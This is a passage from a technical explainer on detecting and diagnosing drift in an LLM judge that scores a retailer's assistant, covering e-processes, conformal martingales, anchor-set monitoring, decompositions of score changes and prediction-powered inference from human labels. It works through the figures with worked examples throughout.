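The delay depends on how fast the logarithm of the evidence grows on average. If the true rate is 30%, it grows by 0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 = 0.153 per label. The alarm goes off when the logarithm reaches ln 20 = 3.0, which takes roughly 20 labels. At a true rate of 20%, growth is only 0.027 per label, and the alarm takes roughly 110 labels. The table adds two earlier examples and the bet that makes the evidence grow fastest at each rate.

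| True disagreement rate | Labels needed with λ = 2 | Best fixed λ | Labels needed with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 20% | 110 | 1.1 | 67 |
| 18% (shorter returns window) | 1,300 | 0.9 | 100 |
| 13.4% (heat-pump launch) | Evidence usually shrinks | 0.4 | 510 |

These are rough averages, and individual runs vary widely. The third row shows that about 100 labels under the new returns policy can detect the change, which no analysis of the scores could do. The last row shows that a bet suited to large changes can miss a moderate one entirely.

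The retailer doesn't need to know the true rate in advance. It can change the bet at any time, as long as each bet depends only on earlier labels. It can also split the starting money between two bets, such as λ = 2 and λ = 0.4. One half must then grow 40-fold to trigger the alarm on its own, which takes about 24 labels at 30% disagreement and 630 at 13.4%.

### Betting on scores without labels

A *conformal test martingale* applies the same idea to a stream of scores. It ranks each new score among the earlier ones and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, these numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler bets against this pattern. If the assistant's answers start to score lower, for instance, low ranks become more common and a bet on low ranks makes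 money. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposed this method for deciding when a model needs retraining.

Scores from after a change join the comparison set, so later scores no longer look unusual. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, avoid this problem by comparing every new score with a fixed reference set. The problem is smaller when there is more history from before the change. A bound in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) implies that, apart from sampling error, ℓ scores from after a change can distort a rank by at most ℓ/(T + ℓ), where T is the number of scores from before it. For 100 scores from after the change, that limit is 0.09 if there were 1,000 before it and 0.50 if there were 100.

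A fixed reference set has sampling error, so bets against it could make money even when nothing has changed. The method therefore deducts from each bet an amount based on the width of a confidence band around the reference distribution. With a standard 95% band, the width is 0.043 for 1,000 reference scores and 0.136 for 100. The evidence can grow systematically only if the new scores' average rank differs from 0.5 by more than this width. Since the band itself may be wrong, the overall chance of a false alarm can be nearly 10% when the band and the test each have a 5% error limit.

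The tax also makes late changes harder to detect, because evidence shrinks during a long quiet period. The retailer's audit has a similar problem. Its normal disagreement rate is 8%, so with λ = 2 the evidence typically falls to about 0.000005 after 100 ordinary labels. If disagreement then jumps to 30%, the alarm takes about 100 labels to go off instead of 20. If the jump comes after 1,000 ordinary labels, the alarm takes more than 800.

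One solution is to start a new gambler at every step, each with a fresh unit of money. This restores quick detection, but the total starting money keeps growing, so only the average run length has a guarantee. Liu and colleagues instead divide a single unit among all possible starting times, giving later gamblers less. Each gambler's share stays untouched until that gambler starts, and the total is still a valid e-process. With the same split and λ = 2 throughout, the retailer's alarm would take about 70 labels to sound if the change came after 100 ordinary labels, and about 90 if it came after 1,000. Liu and colleagues prove that no method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm can do better than a delay that grows with the logarithm of the quiet period.

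They tested this on a classifier's uncertainty scores for photographs, with 1,000 reference images. After 8,000 clean images, they switched to corrupted ones. Their method detected the change after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. Judge scores may be harder to monitor, because the theory assumes continuous scores and judges often give many answers the same score. Adding a tiny random number to every score, including the reference scores, removes the ties. A bet on the average rank would still miss the change if a judge started giving more very low scores and equally more very high ones.

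The retailer can also lower the alarm threshold if it plans to monitor for a fixed period, because Ville's threshold limits false alarms over an unlimited period. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) points out that random numbers between 0 and 1 can stand in for the ranks. The retailer can therefore simulate thousands of unchanged streams and choose the threshold that 5% of them reach.

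### Any change or harmful change?

Some real shifts are harmless, so even a valid alarm about scores can waste people's time. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a sequential test that raises an alarm only if a model's error rises by more than a tolerated amount. The user chooses the error measure, which must be bounded. The retailer could count every disagreement equally, or give more weight to bad answers that pass.

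The test compares two confidence limits. The first is an upper limit U on the normal error rate, which comes from labelled answers collected before monitoring starts. The second is a lower limit L on the average error rate since then, and it has to hold at every moment, not just at one planned check. The alarm goes off when

L > U + tolerance

Suppose the evaluator disagrees with 8% of 1,000 labels from the baseline period. A simple 95% upper limit, U, is about 12%, so a tolerance of five points puts the alarm threshold at 17%. If U and L are instead each given a 2.5% chance of being wrong, U rises slightly and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

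In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas applied several distortions to images of handwritten digits and tested for a ten-point rise in a classifier's error rate. Only shifting the digits' position consistently raised the error rate that much, although to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently caused significant harm. A detector that looks for any change would probably have reacted to the other distortions too.

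They also tested conformal test martingales on simulated data. The martingales behaved similarly under slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift, even though the scores reflected the model's errors. When the harmful shift was present from the first observation, the martingales detected nothing because the data did not change after that. A fixed reference set from before the shift solves this problem, but it does not help distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift.

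However, testing for harm can be slower. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced a weighted conformal martingale that adjusts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when the adjustment no longer works. The paper compared it with the harm test on three datasets where the relation between inputs and correct outputs had changed. With the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, the martingale took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to raise an alarm, while the harm test took 537, 603 and 803. When the requirement was instead an average of 20,000 observations before a false alarm, the gap nearly disappeared on two of the datasets: the martingale took 102, 156 and 143, and the harm test 111, 154 and 193. Both methods used labels. The martingale's alarm is also less informative, because it indicates a change that the adjustment can't explain,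 while the harm test's alarm indicates an error above a stated limit.

The harm test can also be slow because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If the retailer's evaluator disagrees with 8% of the first 1,000 labels and 30% of later ones, it takes about 690 more labels for the average alone to reach 17%. A test for the point of change avoids this problem. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes such a test for harmful shifts, with a shorter expected delay for larger rises in error.

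### Adding machine labels to the audit

Human labels are expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extended the harm test to use labels from a second model as well. At each step, they estimate the error as

η·M_unlabelled + (H_labelled − η·M_labelled)

Here M is the error rate according to the machine labels, H is the error rate according to people, and η is the weight given to the machine labels. The part in brackets corrects for the second model's mistakes. Suppose η = 1 and the second model marks the retailer's evaluator wrong on 12% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. On 100 answers that people also labelled, the second model marks the evaluator wrong on 10% and people mark it wrong on 14%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (14 − 10) = 16%.

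The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the second judge is, because its systematic errors cancel out. The alarm rule stays the same, but L and U have new values. The gap between the estimate and L depends on how much each step's estimate differs from the average of the earlier ones. Good machine labels reduce this variation, so L rises above the alarm level sooner.

Zhang and colleagues call the false-alarm guarantee assumption-free, meaning that it holds regardless of how the data shift or how accurate the second model is. It still requires a bounded error measure, independent samples and at least one human label at every step, and the choice of η may depend only on earlier data.

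In their experiments, each step had one human label and 15 unlabelled items. For an image classifier under increasing noise, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with machine labels and 800 without them, while a method that used no new human labels raised no alarm in the period. They also tested a small language model on answering questions, adding harder ones from step 200. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with machine labels and 530 without them. Machine labels therefore reduced the number of human labels needed before an alarm by 30 to 40, which is useful but modest.

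Stronger labelling models led to earlier alarms. When the weights adapted to past data, the average alarm on the question-answering task came at step 509 with the weakest model and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. With the weight fixed at 1 (η = 1), the alarm with the weakest model came at step 528, hardly earlier than with human labels alone. Machine labels can even slow detection, because at this weight an estimate can fall anywhere from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. The wider range loosens the limits unless the machine labels reduce the variation enough to compensate.

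These delays also assume a lenient 25% limit on the chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen them. The monitored models classified images and answered questions, so the savings for an evaluator may differ. The evaluator's own verdicts can't serve as the machine labels, because comparing them with themselves would always show zero error. When Zhang and colleagues used a classifier's own labels, they estimated error from its confidence instead, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790.

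### Late labels, related answers and many slices

Late labels delay the alarm but need not cause false ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to work when labels arrive later in batches. If the raters take two weeks, another 2,000 answers reach customers in the meantime, but the limit on false alarms still holds. The limit fails if the waiting time depends on the label. For example, customers may complain quickly about bad answers that passed, so the raters confirm those errors first and the early labels contain too many disagreements. The retailer can avoid this by processing labels in the order it sampled the answers, even if labels for some later answers are ready sooner.

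Related answers are a more serious concern because they can break the audit's guarantee, which requires the chance of disagreement to be at most 10% at every step, given everything that has happened so far. Suppose each delivery problem produces three nearly identical answers in a row, and the evaluator misjudges one problem in ten. The overall disagreement rate is exactly 10%, but there is a 10% chance that the first three labels are all disagreements, which is enough for an alarm. After one delivery problem, the false-alarm rate is therefore already twice the limit. The retailer can restore the guarantee by treating each delivery problem as one observation, with x as the share of its answers on which the evaluator and the raters disagree.

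CUSUM's run-length guarantee also assumes independent answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method requires independence too, but with a suitable confidence limit it allows the error rate to drift over time. Conformal martingales need exchangeable scores, and *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions how useful that assumption is when the monitored model keeps learning and produces the scores. Dependence is easy to overlook even in a proof. Prinster and colleagues corrected an earlier version of their theorem after finding a counterexample with only three observations, in which each rank looked random on its own but two were related. The correction did not affect their experiments.

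False alarms still add up across slices when each slice has its own e-process. Bonferroni's correction works here too, even if the slices overlap. With 20 slices, it raises the alarm threshold for each from 20 to 400. Because ln 400 is twice ln 20, the number of labels needed doubles, to about 39 at 30% disagreement and 220 at 20%.

If the retailer only needs to know whether *any* slice has a problem, it can average the evidence from all 20 and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. A single bad slice still has to reach about 400, but five that deteriorate together need only about 80 each. To identify the bad slices, the retailer can use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. This finds the largest k for which the k slices with the most evidence each have at least 400/k, and flags those slices. The expected share of flags that are false is then at most 5%, even when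 slices overlap. Small slices are still slow to monitor. At 30% disagreement, a slice with ten labels a month would need about four months to reach 400, although its evidence carries over from month to month.

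## How can one tell what caused a drift?

When scores or disagreements change, the retailer has to decide whether to repair the assistant, the evaluator or neither. It can compare scores within each group of users, rescore an anchor set, collect fresh human labels, or ask today's raters to label old answers again. The first check is the cheapest because it needs only data the retailer already has.

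### Separating the mix from the scores

Suppose the retailer's average score falls from 0.780 to 0.696 while new users grow from 10% to 40% of the traffic.

| Users | Share before | Share after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 90% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| New | 10% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.780 | 0.696 |

The two groups' averages fell by only 0.02 and 0.03, but the overall average fell by 0.084. If w and w′ are a group's old and new shares, and m and m′ are its old and new averages, the overall change splits into two sums:

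Σ w′m′ − Σ wm = Σ w(m′ − m) + Σ (w′ − w)m′

The first sum, the change within groups, is 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × (−0.03) = −0.021. The second, the effect of the mix, is −0.3 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.57 = −0.063. Three quarters of the fall comes from the larger share of new users. The *mix-adjusted* average, which applies the old shares to the new scores, is 0.759.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study disparities such as wage gaps. Machine-learning researchers apply the idea to a model's errors, and the retailer can do the same with its evaluator's disagreements. After the heat-pump launch, the disagreement rate rose from 8% to 13.4% overall but stayed at 8% among the old customers. The whole rise came from the change in the mix of customers, but it was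 still harmful because more of the answers were now of a kind that the evaluator judged badly.

A new group has no earlier average to compare with. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares the two periods on a population they share, and counts movement towards or away from that population as a change in inputs. Under this method, the retailer would attribute the whole effect of its first heat-pump customers to mix, however good or bad the answers they received were.

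The result also depends on the choice of groups. If warranty questions score 0.20 lower than other questions and their share among existing users grows by ten percentage points, the existing users' average falls by 0.02 without any answer getting worse. Finer groups would reveal this, but they contain fewer answers, so their averages are less precise. With 1,000 answers in each period and a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, the 95% interval for the within-group fall of 0.021 already runs from 0.002 to 0.040. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) limits the search by having an expert decide in advance the smallest group and the smallest change worth investigating.

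### Monitoring the judge with anchors

The fall of 0.021 within groups could mean that the answers got worse or that the judge got stricter. In June 2026, Li proposed telling these causes apart with two e-processes, one monitoring live traffic and the other an anchor set.

In the live monitor, a cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger judge scores a random sample of them to correct the cheap judge's errors. The monitor runs a separate betting-based test for each combination of topic and scoring criterion. It raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the stronger judge's average score for one combination has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. Separate tests matter because a version that pooled all the topics never detected a mild fall in one of them.

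For the anchor monitor, the current strong judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. If y is its score and h is the stored human label, both between 0 and 1, the monitor tracks

g = (y − h + 1)/2

The function g turns the evaluator-minus-human gap into a number between 0 and 1. The baseline is the average of g over the whole anchor set at the start, so an evaluator that has always been slightly generous does not set off the alarm. For example, an evaluator that starts 0.04 above the human labels has a baseline of 0.52. If an update makes it 0.10 stricter, the average of g falls to 0.47, and a bet on values below 0.52 starts to gain. Other bets cover increases and the remaining criteria.

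A changed judge affects both monitors, but a worse assistant affects only the live one, because the anchors are old answers. After a live alarm, Li therefore waits for W more answers (the *guard window*) before blaming the system, in case the anchor monitor also raises an alarm.

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither monitor raises an alarm | No drift |
| The anchor monitor raises an alarm, no later than W answers after any live alarm | Judge |
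| The live monitor raises an alarm, and the anchor monitor does not do so within W answers | System |

If W = 300 and the live alarm comes at answer 600, an anchor alarm at answer 850 leads to the verdict "judge", but one at answer 950 comes too late.

If only the system has changed, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is at most the anchor monitor's false-alarm limit, whatever the value of W. The chance of the opposite mistake, blaming the system when the judge has changed, has no such limit. When a judge gets stricter, both monitors move towards an alarm, and the verdict is wrong if the live monitor alarms more than W answers before the anchor monitor. More anchors, more frequent rescoring and a longer window W all make this less likely. A more sensitive live monitor makes it more likely, so a team that improves only its live monitoring may blame the wrong cause more often.

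### Detection, misattribution and cost

Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset, both with human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change occurred at item 300. Most tests used 60 streams per condition, each with a different random seed. Each monitor had a false-alarm limit of 10%. In the main set-up, the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 30% of the live items and rescored one of 200 anchors after every five live items.

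The experiments included one artificial and two real changes to the judge. The artificial change lowered its scores by 0.25 and added noise. Replacing the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07, and switching to a stricter prompt lowered nearly all of them by 0.04 to 0.23. To simulate a worse product, Li filled one topic with items that the strong judge rated low and the cheap judge rated high.

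The table shows the verdicts for the artificial change with a guard window of 50.

| What changed | HelpSteer2 (60 streams) | TL;DR (60 streams) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 no drift, 2 judge | 58 no drift, 2 judge |
| System | 41 system, 17 no drift, 2 judge | 56 system, 2 no drift, 2 judge |
| Judge | 60 judge | 55 judge, 5 system |
| Both | 60 judge | 59 judge, 1 system |

Missed falls in quality were more common than wrong attributions. Li also counts "judge" as the correct verdict when both the judge and the quality have changed, reasoning that a live alarm can't be trusted while the judge is in doubt. A real fall in quality may then go unreported until the team has dealt with the judge.

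With too few anchors, the method usually misattributed changes in the judge to the system. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 live items, the anchor monitor's median delay rose from 120 items to 420 on HelpSteer2 and from 140 to 440 on TL;DR. The live monitor usually raised its alarm long before the anchor monitor did. When the judge had changed, the method therefore attributed the drift to the system in 98 of 120 streams on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR.

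The stricter prompt was a harder test because it changed scores less. A longer guard window prevented most of the errors without changing how often the method detected a worse system.

| Guard window | HelpSteer2: judge changed, system blamed | TL;DR: judge changed, system blamed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

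(The paper's text gives the last result as 240 correct verdicts out of 240, but its table covers 120 streams.) The prompt lowered the scores of summaries more than those of assistant responses, so the anchor monitor reacted sooner on TL;DR, after a median of 205 items compared with 370 for the responses.

The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash was harder to detect. With 50 anchors, the method detected it in only 7% of streams on either dataset. With 200 anchors, it detected the switch in all 60 streams on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, after a median of about 500 items, or 100 rescorings. It never attributed this change to the system, but that is weak evidence that it attributes drift correctly, because the live monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. Some real updates change scores even less. The five version changes that Sunkavalli measured moved average essay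 scores by 0.019 to 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method would probably miss the smallest with 200 anchors in a stream this short.

Li then ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. Each table cell lists the HelpSteer2 result first, then the TL;DR result.

| Method | False alarms | Flash detected | Stricter prompt detected | Artificial change detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
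| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The z-test looked fast, but on HelpSteer2 it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of the 60 streams. Its 73% detection rate counts those streams as failures. Counting early alarms as failures probably also explains why the e-process gets 97% here for the switch to Flash, when the earlier test reported 60 detections out of 60. Page–Hinkley stayed within its false-alarm limit after calibration on 60 unchanged streams. It detected the large artificial change about as well as the e-process but more slowly, and it missed most cases of the small real change.

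The main set-up cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every live item. The cheap judge contributed 0.125 to this figure, the live sample about 0.30 and the anchors 0.20. A guard window of 300 raised the total to as much as 0.73. A leaner version cost 0.21 but missed most falls in quality. The judge calls themselves cost very little. At Li's price of $0.00156 per strong call, the 200 anchor scorings needed for the retailer's 1,000 answers a week would cost about 31 cents in total. These figures leave out the human labels for the anchors, which would probably cost far more.

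The study is a single-author preprint, and its streams are artificial. Each change was sudden and permanent, and the scores came from a stored file, so an unchanged judge always gave an item the same score. Live judges' scores vary from run to run, so if the team scores the anchors only once at the start, the baseline will be slightly wrong, and an e-process that runs long enough can turn that small error into a false alarm. Averaging several initial scorings reduces this risk.

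### What old anchors miss

An anchor set can misrepresent the effect of an update on live traffic. Zhang and Yang found Gemma 4 stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on their anchors, but by only 0.11 on a wider pool of proposals. The anchor average can also hide a change that affects only one kind of answer. If a judge becomes 0.30 stricter only in Spanish, and 5% of the anchors are Spanish, the average gap on the anchors moves by just 0.015. Li accepts this weakness because separate bets for each topic would leave too few anchors for each bet.

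New users cause a bigger problem, which these experiments did not test because the anchors and the live items came from the same datasets. Suppose Spanish-speaking customers become a large share of the retailer's traffic, and the unchanged evaluator wrongly fails many of the good answers they receive. Live scores fall while scores on the English anchors hold steady, so the method attributes the drift to the system. That is correct by Li's definition, which counts any change in the incoming items as system drift, but an engineer who took it literally would try to fix an assistant that works.

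Simple arithmetic shows why the anchors don't help here. Let T be the true average quality of the answers and e the evaluator's average error on them, so that the dashboard shows T + e. Between two periods, the dashboard changes by

(T₁ − T₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

An evaluator's error cancels out when two sets of scores are compared, provided the error is the same in both. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) relies on this to compare two versions of a model with an imperfect judge. In its test, two samples from the same model showed no difference, whatever mistakes the judge made. But because a constant error cancels out, fixed items can't reveal a mistake the evaluator has always made. The error also may not cancel when the items change. For example, the evaluator's error on Spanish answers may differ from its error on English ones, and fixed English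 items can't show by how much.

The retailer therefore needs fresh labels for answers given to the new customers. Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen Spanish answers, of which the evaluator has passed 65, as in the earlier example. The table shows what they might find in each of the two situations.

| Labels and verdicts | The assistant is worse in Spanish | The evaluator misjudges Spanish |
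|---|---|---|
| Good answers, by human label | 60 | 80 |
| Good answers that pass | 57 (95%) | 61 (76%) |
| Bad answers that pass | 8 of 40 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Total passes | 65 | 65 |

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a similar check for each new model, period or user group. They use labelled data to learn what quality to expect at each judge score, then collect 50 to 200 labels in the new setting and test whether average quality differs from what the scores predict. In an experiment with 4,961 chatbot prompts, expected and actual quality matched on average for three of four new configurations, including one with a larger model. The fourth was a deliberately unhelpful assistant, whose quality was 0.31 lower than expected on a scale from 0 to 1. The check also found a smaller shortfall of 0.065 when GPT-4o mini judged computer programs it had written.

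The chatbot experiment is only indirect evidence about new users, because GPT-5 supplied the labels and every configuration received the same prompts. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the check within bands of similar items when more detail matters.

A failed check does not show the cause either. In English, 95% of the answers that passed were good, as were 20% of those that failed. At those rates, if 65 of 100 Spanish answers passed, the retailer would expect about 69 of the 100 to be good. It would find 60 if the assistant were worse and 80 if the evaluator were misjudging Spanish, and with enough labels the check would fail in both cases. Landesberg and Narayan observed this sensitivity to the share of good items. Their estimates were off by 0.14 when good items made up 30% or 70% of the calibration data but about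 half of the test data. The retailer should therefore compare the evaluator's error rates on good and bad answers separately, as in the table.

Some teams collect such labels routinely. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge that people check every week on a new sample, which includes explanations for newly added titles.

### Old answers and today's raters

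Anchors also fail to detect a change in the human standard. When the retailer shortened its returns window, the judge's scores and the stored labels both stayed the same, so the gap between them did too. The anchor monitor would raise an alarm only after somebody corrected the judge's rubric, because the judge would then disagree with out-of-date labels. Li therefore recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

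To help identify this kind of change, Prinster and colleagues pair their weighted martingale with a second monitor that tracks only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is an extreme change in inputs. If only the weighted martingale does, the relation between inputs and correct outputs has probably changed. For the retailer, if disagreements increased but the questions and answers had not changed, that would suggest a new standard or a changed evaluator. Anchors can help distinguish these two causes. This reasoning is less useful when a new policy and new customers arrive together.

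A more direct test is to give old answers to the current raters without showing them the old labels. Testing organisations call this *trend scoring*. NAEP, the American national school assessment, uses responses from earlier years to qualify its scorers and to check that their scoring is consistent with scoring in adjacent years.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the choice of which old answers to rate again can create a false change. Suppose the raters' standard is the same but they are not perfectly consistent, so that on a second rating 10% of "good" answers become "bad" and 40% of "bad" answers become "good". If 800 of 1,000 ordinary answers were labelled good, 80 labels change in each direction and the total stays the same. But if the retailer selects 100 answers of each kind, 10 change from good to bad and 40 from bad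 to good. The number of good answers rises from 100 to 130, as if the raters had become much more lenient.

Donoghue and Sgammato avoid this by analysing each original score separately. For answers that first received a given score, they compare the new ratings with second ratings from the original period. In this example, the retailer would need to know that 10% and 40% were already the normal rates of change. They point out that the same problem arises when a revised scoring engine rescores old work, so a team should also avoid choosing anchors by the old judge's scores.

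### A diagnostic table

The table shows the expected result of each check when only one cause is present. "Error rates" means how often the evaluator misjudges good and bad answers.

| Cause | Anchor re-scoring | Mix-adjusted scores | Fresh human labels | Old items re-rated by current raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed mix | No change | No change | Quality and error rates are unchanged within each group | Same labels |
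| Changed quality | No change | Usually change | The share of good answers changes, but error rates do not | Same labels |
| Changed evaluator | Usually changes | Usually change | Error rates change, but the share of good answers does not | Same labels |
| Unchanged evaluator wrong on new inputs | No change | May change, or have no earlier score for comparison | Error rates are worse on the new inputs | Same labels |
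| Changed standard | No change until somebody updates the evaluator or the stored labels | No change until somebody updates the evaluator or the assistant | More disagreements where the new standard applies | Different labels |

No single column distinguishes all five causes. Even with fresh labels, the retailer can't tell whether worse error rates come from an updated evaluator or from an unchanged one that never scored these inputs well. It has to rescore anchors to find out.

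A finding of "no change" also rules out only changes large enough for the check to detect. An evaluator update that affects only heat-pump answers won't change the scores of anchor answers about kettles, so its effect might be mistaken for an existing weakness that new inputs have exposed. If the retailer has kept some heat-pump answers and their scores from before the suspected update, it can rescore those answers to check.

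### Several causes at once

When several causes act at once, Li's rule still gives only one verdict, but the retailer can estimate how much each one contributed if it has kept last period's answers. In the example with existing and new users, suppose the current judge rescores those answers and the scores fall by 0.01 for existing users and 0.02 for new ones. The retailer can then change one thing at a time.

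| Answers | Judge | Mix | Existing users | New users | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.780 |
| Old | New | Old | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.769 |
| New | New | Old | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.759 |
| New | New | New | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.696 |

The new judge accounts for 0.011 of the fall, the new answers for 0.010 and the mix for 0.063. Rescoring old live answers is better here than using the anchors' average shift, because the live answers come from the users in question.

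The split depends partly on the order of the steps. If the mix changes first, it accounts for 0.060 and the new judge for 0.014. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every possible order. By this method, the mix accounts for 0.0615, the judge for 0.0125 and the answers for 0.010.

Causes can interact much more strongly than this. If an update makes a judge 0.20 stricter towards new users only, the overall average falls by 0.02 when they are 10% of the traffic and by 0.08 when they are 40%. The update's Shapley value is 0.05 because it splits the joint effect between the update and the change in users, but reversing the update now, with new users at 40%, would raise the average by 0.08.

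Attributing 0.063 of the fall to the mix also assumes that the evaluator scores answers to new users accurately. Suppose people rate a random sample of answers. Their average for existing users matches the evaluator's 0.78, but their average for new users is 0.70, while the evaluator's is 0.57. The real gap in quality between the groups is then 0.08 instead of 0.21. Only 0.024 of the 0.063 comes from serving more users who get worse answers, and the other 0.039 comes from the evaluator scoring those users' answers too low.

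## Which items should people check, and how many?

Suppose the retailer adds the assistant to its phone app. The evaluator passes 80% of the first 10,000 answers there, the same share as in the chat window, so the pass rate gives no sign of a problem. The retailer then picks 200 of the app's answers at random and asks people to label them.

| Human label | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
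|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| Bad | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Only 70% of these answers are good. The evaluator passes 95% of the good ones, the same as in the chat window, but it passes 45% of the bad ones, compared with 20% in the chat window.

### Correcting the pass rate

The Rogan–Gladen correction, q = (p − b)/(a − b), is accurate only if its error rates are accurate. The rates from the chat window give (0.80 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 0.80, which makes the app seem fine, but the rates from the app give (0.80 − 0.45)/(0.95 − 0.45) = 0.70.

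Borrowed error rates can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it trailed by 12.7 points in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large. It trailed by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49) after both models' scores were corrected with one shared set of error rates. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (a − b = 0.09) than for Qwen (a − b = 0.38).

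On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's gaps for them did not differ significantly. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A nonsignificant difference between error rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them.

Local error rates remove this bias, but they are expensive to measure precisely. With N scored answers and labels for n₁ good and n₀ bad ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

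[p(1 − p)/N + q²·a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − q)²·b(1 − b)/n₀]/(a − b)²

For the app, the 95% margin is ±0.092. The share of good answers among the same 200 labels is also 0.70, but its margin is only ±0.064, so the retailer would do better to ignore the evaluator here.

Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that an evaluator equally accurate on good and bad answers must judge at least 85% of each correctly before the correction can beat a plain count, and even then only if about half the answers are good. None of the seven evaluators they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

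In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The correction needed fewer human labels than a plain count for six pairs on text questions and for none on questions with images. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the correction would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but the correction would have needed four times as many labels as a plain count. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have been almost as accurate as Claude.

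Even six successes is an optimistic figure, because the calculation assumes that the team can choose how many good and bad answers to label. For the app, Lee and colleagues' allocation rule would split 200 labels between about 114 good answers and 86 bad ones. The team can't know which answers are bad before labelling them, so it would need to label about 286 random answers to find 86 bad ones.

### Combining scores with labels

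*Prediction-powered inference*, which also underlies the earlier audit with machine labels, makes better use of a random sample. It starts with the evaluator's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between the human label and the evaluator's verdict on the labelled ones. In the app, people call 140 of the 200 answers good and the evaluator passes 160, so the average difference is −0.10. The estimate is

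0.80 + (−0.10) = 0.70

The margin depends on how much the verdicts vary across the 10,000 scored answers and how much the differences vary across the 200 labelled ones. The variance of the verdicts is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The evaluator and the raters disagree on 34 of the 200 answers, or 17%, so the variance of the differences is 0.17 − 0.10² = 0.16 as well. The 95% margin is

1.96·√(0.16/10,000 + 0.16/200) = 0.056

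Almost all of this comes from the 200 labels. Scoring a million answers instead of 10,000 would reduce the margin only to 0.055.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the evaluator counts, using a weight λ that works like η in the machine-label audit. With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the evaluator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the best weight as about

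λ = q(1 − q)(a − b)/[p(1 − p)]

which is 0.66 for the app.

| Method, using 200 random labels from the app | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen with local error rates | 0.70 | 0.092 |
| Labels alone | 0.70 | 0.064 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.70 | 0.056 |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.052 |

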